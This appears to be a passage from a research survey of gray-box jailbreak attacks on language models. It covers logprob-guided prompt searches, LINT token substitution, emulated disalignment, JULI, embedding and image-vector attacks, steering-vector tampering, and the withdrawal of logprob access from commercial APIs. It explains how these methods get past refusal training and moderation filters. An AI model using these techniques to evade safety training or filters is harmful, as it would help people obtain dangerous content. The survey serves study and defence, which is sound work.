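In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) searched for prompts that would make a model produce an exact harmful sentence chosen in advance. They scored each prompt by the logprob of the whole sentence. On the September 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, they succeeded with 86 percent of 574 sentences, at a cost of at most 20 cents each. When they developed prompts on one open model and tried them on another, the prompts never produced the exact sentence.

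Scoring by exact match avoids the errors of a lenient judge, but it measures control over the output more than willingness to help. The model produced 28 percent of the sentences before any search because it tended to continue repetitions in its prompt. This result is weak evidence of whether it would have answered a harmful question.

Small changes to OpenAI's API have made this attack harder. Around September 2023, OpenAI stopped returning logprobs for user-supplied text, which had been the direct way to score a sentence. Hayase and colleagues reconstructed the values from other API features at a higher cost. In March 2024, OpenAI changed how those features interact, which blocked this workaround. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that the change made the attack ineffective, while Hayase and colleagues wrote that a much more expensive version was still possible in May 2024. Neither change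 affected the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which needs only the logprob of the reply's first word.

Like Finlayson and colleagues, both teams found that logprobs varied between identical queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that this made their search less effective. Hayase and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.068 in a sentence's logprob, which was small compared with the typical difference of at least 3 between the best and worst prompts under consideration. When they sent their finished prompts again, about 90 percent produced the sentence a second time.

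Safety filters that return scores can be vulnerable to the same kind of search. Hayase and colleagues attacked text-moderation-007, OpenAI's early-2024 classifier for harmful text. It returned a score for each category of harm, and the attack searched for an ending that lowered the sum of the scores. One ending got 99.2 percent of 554 new harmful sentences past the filter. The filter had missed about a third of the full set without any attack, so the gain was large but smaller than 99.2 percentage points.

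Distribution Jailbreak, the attack by Fu and colleagues, also scores prompts by output probabilities.

### What the missing gradients cost

An attacker with logits but no weights has to guess which changes to a prompt are worth trying, whereas GCG uses gradients to pick promising ones. Nurlanov and colleagues' comparison of GCG with a stripped-down version of RAILS, their gray-box attack, is a fairly direct test of how much this matters. They ran both on Llama-2-7B with the same amount of compute, the same prompt length and a single attempt per request. RAILS succeeded on 42±4 percent of requests and GCG on 45±5 percent, a difference smaller than either margin.

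This result agrees with that of Pandya and colleagues, who found that GCG's loss curves were nearly identical with and without gradient guidance. Llama-2-7B dates from July 2023, and both studies cover only a few open models. Still, they suggest that gradients are helpful but not necessary in this kind of search, and that the output probabilities provide most of the useful information.

RAILS has one advantage over GCG when an attacker develops prompts on surrogate models. Gradients refer to one model's own tokens, which makes it hard to combine models with different tokenizers. RAILS changes the text and asks each model for its score, so the tokenizers need not match. Nurlanov and colleagues developed prompts on sets of three open models and sent them to commercial ones:

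| Surrogate models | GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

The attack was black-box towards the commercial models, so these results do not depend on whether OpenAI or Google still returns logprobs. No single set of surrogate models produced both headline figures, 82.9 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22.0 percent on GPT-4 Turbo.

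Nurlanov and colleagues take the rise from 12.2 to 22.0 percent on GPT-4 Turbo as evidence that more varied tokenizers make prompts transfer better. This evidence is weak because they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 instead of adding a model, and the same swap lowered the success rate on the other two targets. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 41 requests. If that was the size, the rise was from five successes to nine, and the transferred version of GCG, at 19.5 percent, had eight.

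### An agreeable opening is not yet a harmful answer

Most of these searches score how likely the reply is to open agreeably, but the attacker wants the rest of the reply to be harmful too. Hayase and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the entire sentence they wanted the model to produce. This works only if the attacker already knows the sentence, so it doesn't help someone who is trying to get information from the model.

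If a reply that opens with a refusal almost never turns harmful, the chance of success is roughly

$$\Pr(\text{harmful}) \approx \Pr(\text{agreeable opening}) \times \Pr(\text{harmful} \mid \text{agreeable opening})$$

The search measures only the first factor, the probability of an agreeable opening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt produces an agreeable opening 95 percent of the time and 40 percent of those replies go on to be harmful, for a success rate of 38 percent. Another prompt produces an agreeable opening 70 percent of the time and 80 percent of those replies go on to be harmful, for a success rate of 56 percent. A search that ranks prompts by how likely the opening is would choose the first prompt, which succeeds less often. The second factor, the probability that a harmful reply follows that opening, can fall during the search if changes that make the opening more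 likely also make the request harder to understand.

Qian and colleagues forced Llama-3.1-8B, released in July 2024, to begin its responses agreeably. They counted a response as a success if it contained no standard refusal phrase, and 53 percent met that test. But a GPT judge rated the responses 1.18 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means harmless. Many went back to refusing after the agreeable opening or contained nothing useful.

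Wang et al. found the same on Llama-3-8B, using their own 0-to-5 score, which is meant to measure how much usable harmful information an answer contains. Answers scored 0.41 with an agreeable opening and 0.39 with no attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the agreeable opening raised the score from 0.06 to 1.21, so the size of the gap depends on the model.

RAILS narrows the gap by checking complete answers. Nurlanov and colleagues kept a varied selection of the prompts the search had tried, including some with slightly worse scores, and used a classifier to check which ones led to harmful answers. With this step and a single final attempt, success on Llama-2-7B rose to 78±3 percent, from 42 percent for the stripped-down version. Allowing several attempts added only two points. The highest-scoring prompts tended to be near-copies of one another, so if one failed, the others usually did too.

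This selection step affects the results far more than the choice between logits and gradients, and it relies on the model's text, which a black-box attacker also sees. The ablation did not test GCG with the same step, which might have improved GCG as much. RAILS's best result on Llama-2-7B, 90.2 percent against 43.9 for GCG, is therefore a poor measure of the benefit of gray-box access. RAILS had up to 20 attempts per request in that comparison, and the GCG figure comes from earlier work. The random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which starts from a handwritten prompt, reached 82.0 percent on Llama-2-7B and beat RAILS on Llama-3-8B, by 95.0 percent to 92.7.

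A judge that reads the whole answer can still overrate it. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that even a score of 10 out of 10 from GPT-4 does not mean that the answer would help an attacker.

### Choosing tokens the model passed over

*Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces LINT, an attack that alters the model's answer as it is generated rather than the prompt. Where the answer turns towards refusal, LINT substitutes a token that the model ranked lower and lets the model continue from there.

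The tests of LINT covered 50 harmful requests and five open models from 2023, including three sizes of Llama 2. Each substitution had 1,000 ranked alternatives available. LINT succeeded on the first try for an average of 92 percent of requests. The standard for success was stricter than in most such studies because team members checked each answer for relevance, completeness and clarity after two classifiers had marked it as toxic.

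The models often started refusing again partway through an answer. They typically wrote 74 to 90 tokens before LINT had to make another substitution, and a complete answer took two or three. When the researchers allowed only one substitution, at the start, successes on Llama-2-70B fell from 47 of 50 requests to 26. This fits the idea that safety training acts mostly on the opening of a reply, but it also shows that these models can refuse later.

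LINT's success rate depended heavily on how many alternatives were available to it. On Llama-2-70B, the rate fell from 94 percent with 1,000 alternatives to 8 percent with the top five. OpenAI's API returned only five, yet LINT succeeded on 76 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, released in September 2023, and 46 percent of requests to text-davinci-003, released in November 2022 and since withdrawn. Useful alternatives evidently ranked lower in the more strongly trained Llama model.

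However, a short list gave much less protection when LINT could also set an agreeable opening for the answer. With five alternatives, LINT's success rate rose from 8 to 66 percent on Llama-2-70B and from 46 to 92 percent on text-davinci-003. A provider may therefore gain little from shortening the list if users can still write the start of the answer.

### Using the difference between two models

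Two attacks from early 2024 promote tokens based on a comparison between a model with safety training and one without it. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) uses two small models, one safe and one unsafe, to steer a much larger safe model such as Llama-2-70B (July 2023). At each step, the attack uses the difference between the small models' probabilities to shift the large model's probabilities. As the answer gets longer, the small models' influence fades and the large model supplies most of the content.

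*Emulated Disalignment* (2024) compares a safety-trained model with its own base model. A standard result about reinforcement learning, which Qian and colleagues set out, explains why the comparison is so informative. If training maximises a safety reward *R* while keeping the model close to its base version, the best possible safety-trained model satisfies

$$\log \pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) = \frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

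Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability a model gives to answer *y* after request *x*, β controls how close the model must stay to its base version, and *Z*(*x*) is a constant for each request. The difference between the two logprobs therefore equals the reward, apart from scale and a constant. Anyone who can compare the two models' logprobs can work out which answers the training favoured and steer the output away from them.

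*Emulated Disalignment* tested models with different amounts of safety training and found that the safer a model was, the more harmful its answers tended to become under the attack. The formula also helps explain this result, since stronger training leaves a larger difference to reverse. At the strongest levels, however, the attack did much worse than training a model directly to be harmful.

The attack's practical threat is limited. An attacker who has the base model already has a model without refusal training, though it may follow instructions badly. Companies that sell access to a safety-trained model rarely offer its base version, so the attack mainly concerns open models, whose logits anyone can still read.

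Later tests give mixed results for both methods. Wang et al. measured an information score on Llama-3-8B (April 2024) of 3.02 for emulated disalignment and 1.26 for weak-to-strong jailbreaking. On the small Qwen2.5-1.5B (September 2024), emulated disalignment scored 0.60, below the 2.14 the model scored with no attack. Qian et al. report results for weak-to-strong jailbreaking on two open models from mid-2024, using AdvBench requests. It avoided refusal phrases on 82.7 percent of requests to Llama-3.1-70B but only 5.7 percent of those to Gemma-2-27B.

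### JULI and the top five tokens

JULI, the attack by Wang et al., uses a small network instead of a second language model. The network reads the target's logprobs at each step and adjusts them before the attack picks the next token. It learns from about a hundred harmful examples. When the researchers ran the network without the target's logprobs, it produced mostly gibberish, so the content of a successful answer comes from the target.

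The attack works because most of the tokens it needs are already among the target model's most likely next tokens. Wang et al. took 100 harmful reference answers and checked, at each position, whether the next token was among the target's five most likely. For several models, more than 85 percent of the tokens were in the top five.

That figure is easy to misread because much of any text consists of common words and word endings that a model can predict from what came before, and Wang et al. give no matching figure for harmless answers. If each token independently had an 85 percent chance of being listed, the chance that all the tokens of a 100-token answer were listed would be about one in 11 million. But an attack only needs a usable token at each step, since many answers other than the reference answer would also work.

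JULI had an information score of 3.19 out of 5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025. Google's API returned five logprobs per token at the time of the test. The next best method, FLIP, scored 1.38. It disguises the request by reversing text and needs no logprobs. JULI's lead was much smaller on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same year, at 1.74 to 1.33. Wang et al. suggest that JULI does better on Pro because that model has more knowledge to draw out.

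These are average ratings by a GPT-4 judge, and they can't be converted into success rates. The team designed its own scale because existing scores were often high for answers that offered help but contained nothing useful. On 120 answers, the new score agreed with human raters about as well as two raters agreed with each other. Measured by exact agreement, it matched human ratings much better than the usual harmfulness score did.

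Wang et al. varied the number of visible logprobs on Llama-3-8B to measure how much a short list hinders the attacker. MaliciousInstruct is a second public set of harmful requests.

| What the attack could use | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| All logprobs and the target's output layer | 3.44 | 3.13 |
| All logprobs (about 128,000) | 3.05 | 2.83 |
| Top 50 | 2.67 | 2.79 |
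| Top 10 | 2.09 | 1.23 |
| Top 5 | 2.21 | 1.67 |

Going from all logprobs to the top five lowers JULI's score by more than a quarter on AdvBench and by about two fifths on MaliciousInstruct, although Wang et al. call the decrease "not significant". Differences of a few tenths probably mean little, since repeated runs with different random starting values ranged from 2.30 to 2.82. That would explain why five logprobs appear to work better than ten. JULI still loses much less from a short list than LINT, which scored 0.93 with the top five on the same model.

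JULI's results against defended models depend strongly on how much of the model it can access. The circuit breakers defence trains a model to disrupt its own hidden states when they move towards harmful content. It lowered JULI's AdvBench score on Llama-3-8B from 3.44 to 2.35 when the attack could use the output layer. When the attack had only the top five logprobs, the defence lowered the score from 2.21 to 0.75, close to the defended model's score of 0.41 with no attack. On a scale that runs to 5, a score of 0.75 suggests that the defence mostly worked, although Wang et al. stress that it was higher than other methods achieved through an API.

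Emulated disalignment scored 3.36 against the same defended model. The score makes sense because the attack takes its answers from the base model, which the defence does not change.

Wang et al. also attacked the version of Llama-2-7B that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover from a harmful opening. An agreeable opening scored 0.00 on this model, down from 1.74 on the original, so the training worked against that attack. JULI, with access to all logprobs and the output layer, scored 3.98, slightly more than the 3.50 it reached on the original. Training a model to recover from a bad start gives little protection against an attacker who can also intervene at every later token. Wang et al. do not report a test of this model with only the top five logprobs.

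### Learning what safety training rewards

The Reward Stealing Attack, which Qian and colleagues published in October 2026, is meant to work like emulated disalignment but without the target's base model. It uses an open safety-trained model's answers to harmful requests to train a separate model that approximates the reward behind that behaviour. The attack then reverses this reward to steer a target away from the tokens that safety training favours. Because the separate model takes text as input, the target may have a different vocabulary.

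Qian and colleagues learned the reward from Llama-3.1-8B and used it against other models. In the table, success means only that the response contained no standard refusal phrase.

| Target | Released | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 75.2% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 18.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | June 2024 | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | July 2024 | 86.2% | 91.0% |
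| Qwen2.5-14B | September 2024 | 48.5% | 60.5% |

The learned reward transfers best to a larger model of the same family. Qian and colleagues take the results as a sign that safety training leaves similar traces in different models, but the low rates on Gemma and GPT-4o suggest that much of what the attack learns is specific to Llama. According to the paper, the attack on the two OpenAI models used the top logprobs that the API still exposed. It did better than GCG on both, though GCG reached only 10.2 percent on GPT-4o with AdvBench.

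The success rates probably overstate the harm. On Gemma-2-27B, 26.5 percent of responses to AdvBench counted as successes, but the GPT judge's average rating was 1.15 out of 5. If the refusals all scored 1, the successes averaged about 1.6. The GPT-4o results suggest the opposite. Its average rating on HarmBench was 2.39, but with a success rate of 15.5 percent, the average would be 1.62 even if every success scored 5 and every other response scored 1. Either the ratings cover only some of the responses, or the judge found harm in answers that the phrase list counted as refusals.

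### What each attack needs

The attacks that change the answer differ most in what the attacker must have besides the target's probabilities:

| Attack | What it reads from the target | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| LINT | Ranked alternatives: 1,000 in the main test, five on OpenAI's models | A model that rates possible continuations |
| Weak-to-strong jailbreaking | Token probabilities | A small safe model and a small unsafe one with the target's vocabulary |
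| Emulated disalignment | Token probabilities | The target's base model |
| JULI | Top five logprobs, or more where available | A small trained network and the target's tokenizer |
| Reward Stealing Attack | Top-k logprobs | A reward model learned from an open model |

Wang et al. list LINT as needing the top 500 tokens. This is consistent with its weak results on Llama when it had fewer, but Zhang et al. did run it with five. LINT is also slow. On Llama-3-8B, Wang et al. measured about 100 seconds per answer for LINT and less than one second for JULI.

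All five attacks also require the attacker to choose a token that the model did not pick and make the model continue from the altered answer, which logprobs alone don't allow. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and so could users of older commercial interfaces that continued whatever text they received. In a chat API, it requires prefill or something equivalent. The attacks that only score prompts don't need this, because they end with an ordinary prompt that anyone can send.

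## Attacks through embeddings and hidden states

Researchers have overcome refusal training on many open models by supplying embeddings in place of text, sometimes in fewer than ten steps. Most of these attacks compute gradients, which makes them white-box. Fewer experiments have tested attacks that supply vectors without using gradients.

### Vectors that no text can produce

A text prompt can only select rows from the model's embedding table. Take a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Whatever question a user types, each position in the prompt holds one of 128,000 vectors. If the interface accepts vectors instead and stores each number in 16 bits, the same position has room for

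$$\left(2^{16}\right)^{4096} = 2^{65{,}536} \approx 10^{19{,}728}$$

different bit patterns. Since 128,000 is about 2<sup>17</sup>, a text would need roughly 3,860 tokens to offer as many possibilities as that one vector. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10<sup>1,233</sup> vectors to choose from.

Most of those vectors are useless, because the model was trained only on the ones in its table. An attacker benefits more from the space being continuous. Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, but the smallest possible change to text is replacing one token with another, which may be too large a change for the gradient to predict its effect well. That may be why Pandya and colleagues found that GCG's search did almost as well without gradients. A vector can be changed in steps small enough for the gradient to be accurate, so gradients probably matter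 much more in attacks on embeddings.

Vectors that jailbreak a model can rarely be converted into text prompts that also work. Replacing each vector with its nearest token often makes the attack fail, a problem that *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls the "projection gap". In the same paper's tests, an existing method for closing this gap performed poorly for jailbreaks. The vectors also work on only one model, because different models have different embedding spaces.

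A text filter cannot check a prompt sent as embedding vectors. The server could convert each vector to its nearest token and filter the resulting text, but the conversion loses the attacker's changes. The text is meaningless if the vectors lie far from every token, and identical to the original prompt if they lie close to the original tokens. A filter on the model's answers still works because the answers are ordinary text.

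### Attacks that compute gradients

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, argued that embeddings were a neglected weakness of open models. Their attack got Llama-2-7B to start its answer by agreeing to every AdvBench request, after an average of 8.8 passes through the model. Some answers then got stuck repeating a phrase.

The follow-up by Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), *Soft Prompt Threats*, tested the attack on four open models with about seven billion parameters each and compared it with fine-tuning, the usual way to remove refusals from a model whose weights are available. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B for 50 steps made it comply with 88.8 percent of test requests. A single set of vectors, optimised on 130 other requests, matched this rate after 30 steps and reached 93.6 percent after 90. The paper measured compliance by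 checking responses against a list of phrases.

Schwinn and colleagues also used vectors to look for knowledge of the Harry Potter books in a version of Llama-2-7B that its developers had trained to forget them. The original model answered 34.5 percent of their questions correctly, and the altered model answered 3.6 percent. The best attack recovered correct answers to 30.9 percent, counting a question as solved if any of several attempts was right. But sampling the altered model's answers 100 times without an attack recovered 27.8 percent, only 3.1 percentage points less.

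The success rates on harmful requests also look lower under stricter judging. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) retested the 2024 attack alongside their own attack, PEO. They counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged it so. The table shows results on AdvBench.

| Target | 2024 attack, phrase list | 2024 attack, two judges | PEO, phrase list | PEO, two judges |
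|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 69.8% | 46.2% | 70.6% | 78.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40.6% | 49.2% | 59.6% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.7% | 18.1% | 88.3% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 18.3% | 38.7% | 72.7% |

On Llama-3.2-3B, most of the older attack's successes according to the phrase list contained nothing that both judges considered harmful. On Qwen3-4B, the phrase list counted many of PEO's harmful answers as refusals because they included a word such as "illegal".

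The 2024 attack adds new vectors after the request, while PEO only moves the request's own embeddings, so slightly that each one is still closest to its original token. Converting the vectors back to text would therefore give the harmful request exactly as the attacker first wrote it. A filter could block that request for its content, but it would find no sign of an attack.

Such a small change can switch off a refusal probably partly because the vector has so many dimensions. A model's layers compute weighted sums of the numbers they receive. Suppose all the weights in one of these sums are 1 or −1. An attacker who changes all 4,096 numbers in a vector by 0.001, choosing each sign to increase that sum, raises it by about 4.1 but moves the vector a distance of only 0.001 × √4,096 = 0.064.

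PEO outperformed the other attacks partly because it had up to four rounds on each request, while they had one. On Llama-2-7B, the share of answers that passed the phrase list rose from 21.7 percent after the first round to 59.6 percent after the fourth. PEO also did less well on HarmBench, where both judges rated the answers harmful for 37.5 to 50 percent of requests, depending on the model. More than a third of the HarmBench requests failed on all four models.

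These attacks are white-box. Li and colleagues use that label, and both of Schwinn's papers assume an attacker with full access to an open model. Such an attacker could fine-tune the model instead, so the attacks make misuse of open models easier but don't give anyone a new capability. They provide little evidence about what a customer could do by sending vectors to someone else's model.

### A search that needs no gradients

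In *Embedding Poisoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the embeddings of particular words in harmful requests by varying amounts and observed how Llama-2-7B responded. Small changes did not stop the model from refusing. Large ones made it lose track of the question or produce nonsense. With changes in between, the model often still understood the request but no longer refused it.

Because the responses changed in this order, Yuan and colleagues could search for the middle range by reading the model's replies, without gradients. On 150 harmful requests to six open models released between 2023 and early 2025, the search succeeded 96.4 percent of the time on average. It needed about 42 queries per request, ranging from 8 on Vicuna-13B to 167 on Gemma-7B. In the same tests, the attack by Schwinn and colleagues averaged 56.9 percent, because many answers began agreeably but did not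 become harmful.

The 96.4 percent figure overstates the attack's success. The same classifiers decided when to stop searching and whether the attack had worked, so whenever they wrongly flagged an answer as harmful, the search ended and counted as a success. Random sampling may also have raised the rate, since each new query gave the model another chance to comply. On Llama-3.1-8B, the changes that succeeded were more than 20 times smaller with random sampling than at temperature 0, so some of them may have had very little effect.

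The search uses gray-box access, since it sets embeddings and reads text. However, Yuan and colleagues imagined an attacker who publishes a tampered copy of an open model on a site such as Hugging Face, with added code that alters the embeddings whenever a user types certain harmful requests. The weights would stay the same, so checking them would not reveal the tampering. That attacker controls the model's files, which is much more access than an API customer has.

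### Steering a model towards safe answers

The clearest evidence that someone with access to the input embeddings can change a model's behaviour comes from a defence. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjusted the embeddings of prompts to make the answers less harmful. Their only feedback was a harm score between 0 and 1 that OpenAI's moderation service gave each answer, and they used no weights, gradients, hidden states or logits.

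Without gradients, they had to estimate which way to move. Write *X* for the prompt's embeddings and Φ(*X*) for the harm score of the resulting answer. Adding a small amount μ of random noise *U* to the embeddings and scoring the new answer gives an estimate of the slope in that direction:

$$\frac{\Phi(X + \mu U) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}$$

Averaging several random directions, each weighted by its slope, gives a rough gradient. A ten-token question has 40,960 numbers in its embeddings, so measuring the effect of each one separately would take about 41,000 queries. Eight noisy copies per step were enough, which suggests that many directions lead to a safe answer.

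The table shows how many answers the moderation service flagged as harmful before and after the adjustment. The first prompt set has 2,000 jailbreaks, and the second has 400 plain harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Model | Jailbreak prompts, before | After | HarmBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 218 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
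| Phi-3.5-mini | 126 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 278 | 59 | 42 | 14 |

On every model but Gemma, one or two steps were usually enough. The adjusted vectors always converted back to the original text, as they did with PEO. The effect depended on the direction of the change. An earlier defence that adds undirected noise to embeddings left 199 flagged answers on Llama-3.1-8B's jailbreak prompts, compared with 218 without a defence, and slightly increased the number on HarmBench.

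The zeros in the table overstate how safe the answers were, because the same service guided the adjustment and graded the result. The service also received only the first 128 tokens of each answer. Still, the experiment shows that someone who can set embeddings and read text can change what a safety-trained model does.

Saglam and Kalogerias also tried running the method in reverse, towards harmful answers, but it failed. They think this is because a refusal and the answers to all nearby prompts score close to zero, so the difference in the formula is almost pure noise and gives no direction to follow. Text-only attackers have the same difficulty when a model keeps repeating one refusal. Starting from a harmful answer is easier because the score has room to fall.

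Yuan and colleagues did find harmful answers without gradients, but they allowed much larger changes. Saglam and Kalogerias kept every vector close to its starting direction and report their failure in a short discussion without figures. The evidence suggests that someone limited to vectors and text can sometimes get past refusals, at least on open models of up to 13 billion parameters, but small local adjustments do not seem to be enough.

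Whether providers should offer this access is already debated. In the Salesforce position paper *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that model providers should accept vectors so that business customers can tailor models to their needs. In their sentiment-classification test, vectors tuned with gradients kept improving as training data grew, while optimised text prompts soon levelled off. They acknowledge that tuning without gradients generally gives worse results.

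Yang and colleagues argue that vectors carry the same security risk as text. A customer would still see only the model's output, so vectors could reveal nothing that text could not reveal in principle. They grant that vectors might make a given behaviour more efficient to find, and they do not claim to have proved their argument. The argument addresses leaks of information about the model. It does much less to rule out jailbreaks, where the model can already produce the harmful answer and the attacker only has to find an input that elicits it. If vectors give customers finer control, as the Salesforce test suggests, they could do the same for attackers.

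A few inference servers accept embeddings as input. Ordinary chat services do not, but many of them accept images, which also reach the language model as vectors.

### Images as a source of vectors

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small projection layer maps them into the language model's embedding space, and the language model processes them alongside the text embeddings. A user who uploads a picture therefore controls some of the language model's input vectors, within the limits of what the encoder can produce. Pixel values can change in very small steps, so the image input is nearly continuous.

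Developers often reuse a public encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. In *Jailbreak in pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) showed that an attacker can exploit this reuse without access to the language model. They used the encoder's gradients to alter a harmless-looking picture until its vectors nearly matched those of a harmful one. They then paired the picture with a vague question about its contents, so that the text alone contained nothing for the model to refuse.

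Three people judged the answers. The best version of the attack succeeded 87 percent of the time on LLaVA and 63 percent on LLaMA-Adapter V2, two open models from 2023. Shayegani and colleagues warn against concluding that LLaMA-Adapter V2 is safer, because it was worse at understanding images in general. The averages come from 6,400 queries, but these repeat a small set of pictures and questions 25 times each.

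The attack succeeded less than 1 percent of the time when the target was a written description of something harmful. CLIP places pictures and text in separate regions of its embedding space, so a picture altered to match a text vector probably ends up far from any normal picture, where the language model can't interpret it.

In this attack, the attacker has the weights and gradients of one part of the target but only text from the rest, so none of the usual access labels fits neatly. NIST defines gray-box by how much the attacker knows about the model, which suits this attack better than a definition based on what the interface exposes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats encoders as one kind of surrogate model and classifies attacks that rely on them as black-box.

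Shayegani and colleagues warned that closed models built on public encoders might be exposed, but they measured their success rates on open models. A later paper, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), optimised images against whole models and tested them on others, using more than 40 models in all. The images rarely worked on a model they were not made for. Transfer only partly succeeded even between models that started out identical and differed in how much further training they had. It failed when the models had learned to connect images and text by different training schedules, so knowing the encoder may not be enough for an attack to transfer.

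Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that earlier attacks transferred poorly because their images fit one surrogate model too closely. They report much better transfer from a method that avoids this, so poor transfer may be more a weakness of the older attacks than a lasting protection.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) gives some idea of how much control an encoder offers over newer open models. The researchers altered images using only the encoder, which made up between 1.6 and 18 percent of each model's parameters. They were trying to make the models misdescribe pictures, not to jailbreak them. All four models described something other than the original picture at least 93 percent of the time. Making a model describe one particular other picture was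 far harder, with success rates from about 2 percent on Phi-3.5-Vision to 47 percent on Granite-Vision. An attack like that of Shayegani and colleagues needs this second kind of control, since the model has to recognise a particular harmful subject.

An attacker may not need the encoder. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested black-box image attacks on six leading models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, harmful requests encoded in pictures succeeded 40.9 percent of the time, compared with 10.7 percent for an equivalent code in text. The researchers conclude that safety training on text does not automatically cover requests made through images. That gap could also explain part of the 2023 results, in which case matching the vectors may have served mainly to hide the harmful subject from people and filters.

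### Reading hidden states and writing them

An attacker might also read or modify a model's hidden states beyond the embedding layer. Reading them, like reading logprobs, only provides feedback for finding a prompt that works. The attack in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* uses hidden states to guide a search for text to add to a request.

An attacker who reads embedding vectors can also recover text that someone else wrote. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) studied commercial embedding models, which condense a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The researchers recovered the exact wording of 47.4 percent of short health-related instructions and 24.5 percent of general ones from the vectors of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. This threatens privacy but does not make a chatbot comply with a harmful request.

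Someone who can modify a model's hidden states can change its answers directly. The usual technique, activation steering, adds a fixed vector to the hidden states while the model runs. People use it for harmless purposes such as adjusting style or format, but it can accidentally weaken refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 4 percent of harmful requests without steering and 42 percent when steered towards "self-awareness", a trait with no obvious link to harm. Adding simple jailbreak prompts raised the figure to 80 percent.

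The paper attributes the problem to overlap between steering vectors and the refusal direction. A vector for one trait may point partly away from refusal, so adding it also makes the model less likely to refuse. When the researchers removed each vector's component along the refusal direction, the effect on safety shrank. *Steering Externalities* (2026) similarly found that harmless steering lowered the probability of refusal words at the start of an answer and moved the hidden states of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones.

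An attacker can exploit this overlap without access to the target model. Users share steering vectors and the example texts used to compute them. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) shows that a contributor can tamper with the examples so that a vector meant to control formatting also suppresses refusals. A user who downloads the examples and applies the resulting vector then makes the attacker's change to the hidden states.

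## Where gray-box access exists in practice

Most of the attacks described so far ran on open models, whose weights the researchers could download. Outside the laboratory, gray-box access matters only when someone can see or set part of a model's computation but cannot get the weights. In 2024, every paying OpenAI customer had this kind of access. The leading AI companies have since withdrawn much of it from their newest models. It remains available on some older and smaller models, some companies' private versions of public models, and some servers that accept unusual kinds of input.

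### Logprobs from closed models

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an API. Like any other customer, the attacker needs only an account and a way to pay.

Logprobs have legitimate uses. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) promoted them on Google's behalf to developers using its Gemini models, which can return up to 20 alternatives for each token. In one example, Gemini labels a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, or a probability of 97.9 percent, while "Positive" has 0.8 percent and "Negative" 0.4 percent. If the top two had been close, the developer could have had a person check the sentence.

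Google never supported logprobs consistently. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer hit a daily limit after three calls, and another got errors from several Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a developer's code worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash one day and failed the next. Early versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro also returned logprobs at first, but in 2026 the developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* began to get an error instead.

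Some months later, a Google customer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that logprobs still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the two newer models, and asked Google whether this was a bug or a decision. Google's staff answered that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs and that this was working as intended, but gave no reason. The exchange took place after Gemini 3.6 Flash came out on 21 July 2026.

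That leaves the 2.5 models, which Google has limited since 18 September 2026 to customers who had actively used them before, according to its Gemini API release notes (2026). The release note for Gemini 4 Argon, dated 13 October 2026, does not mention logprobs, and the forum reply covered only the 3.X models, so neither shows whether Gemini 4 returns them.

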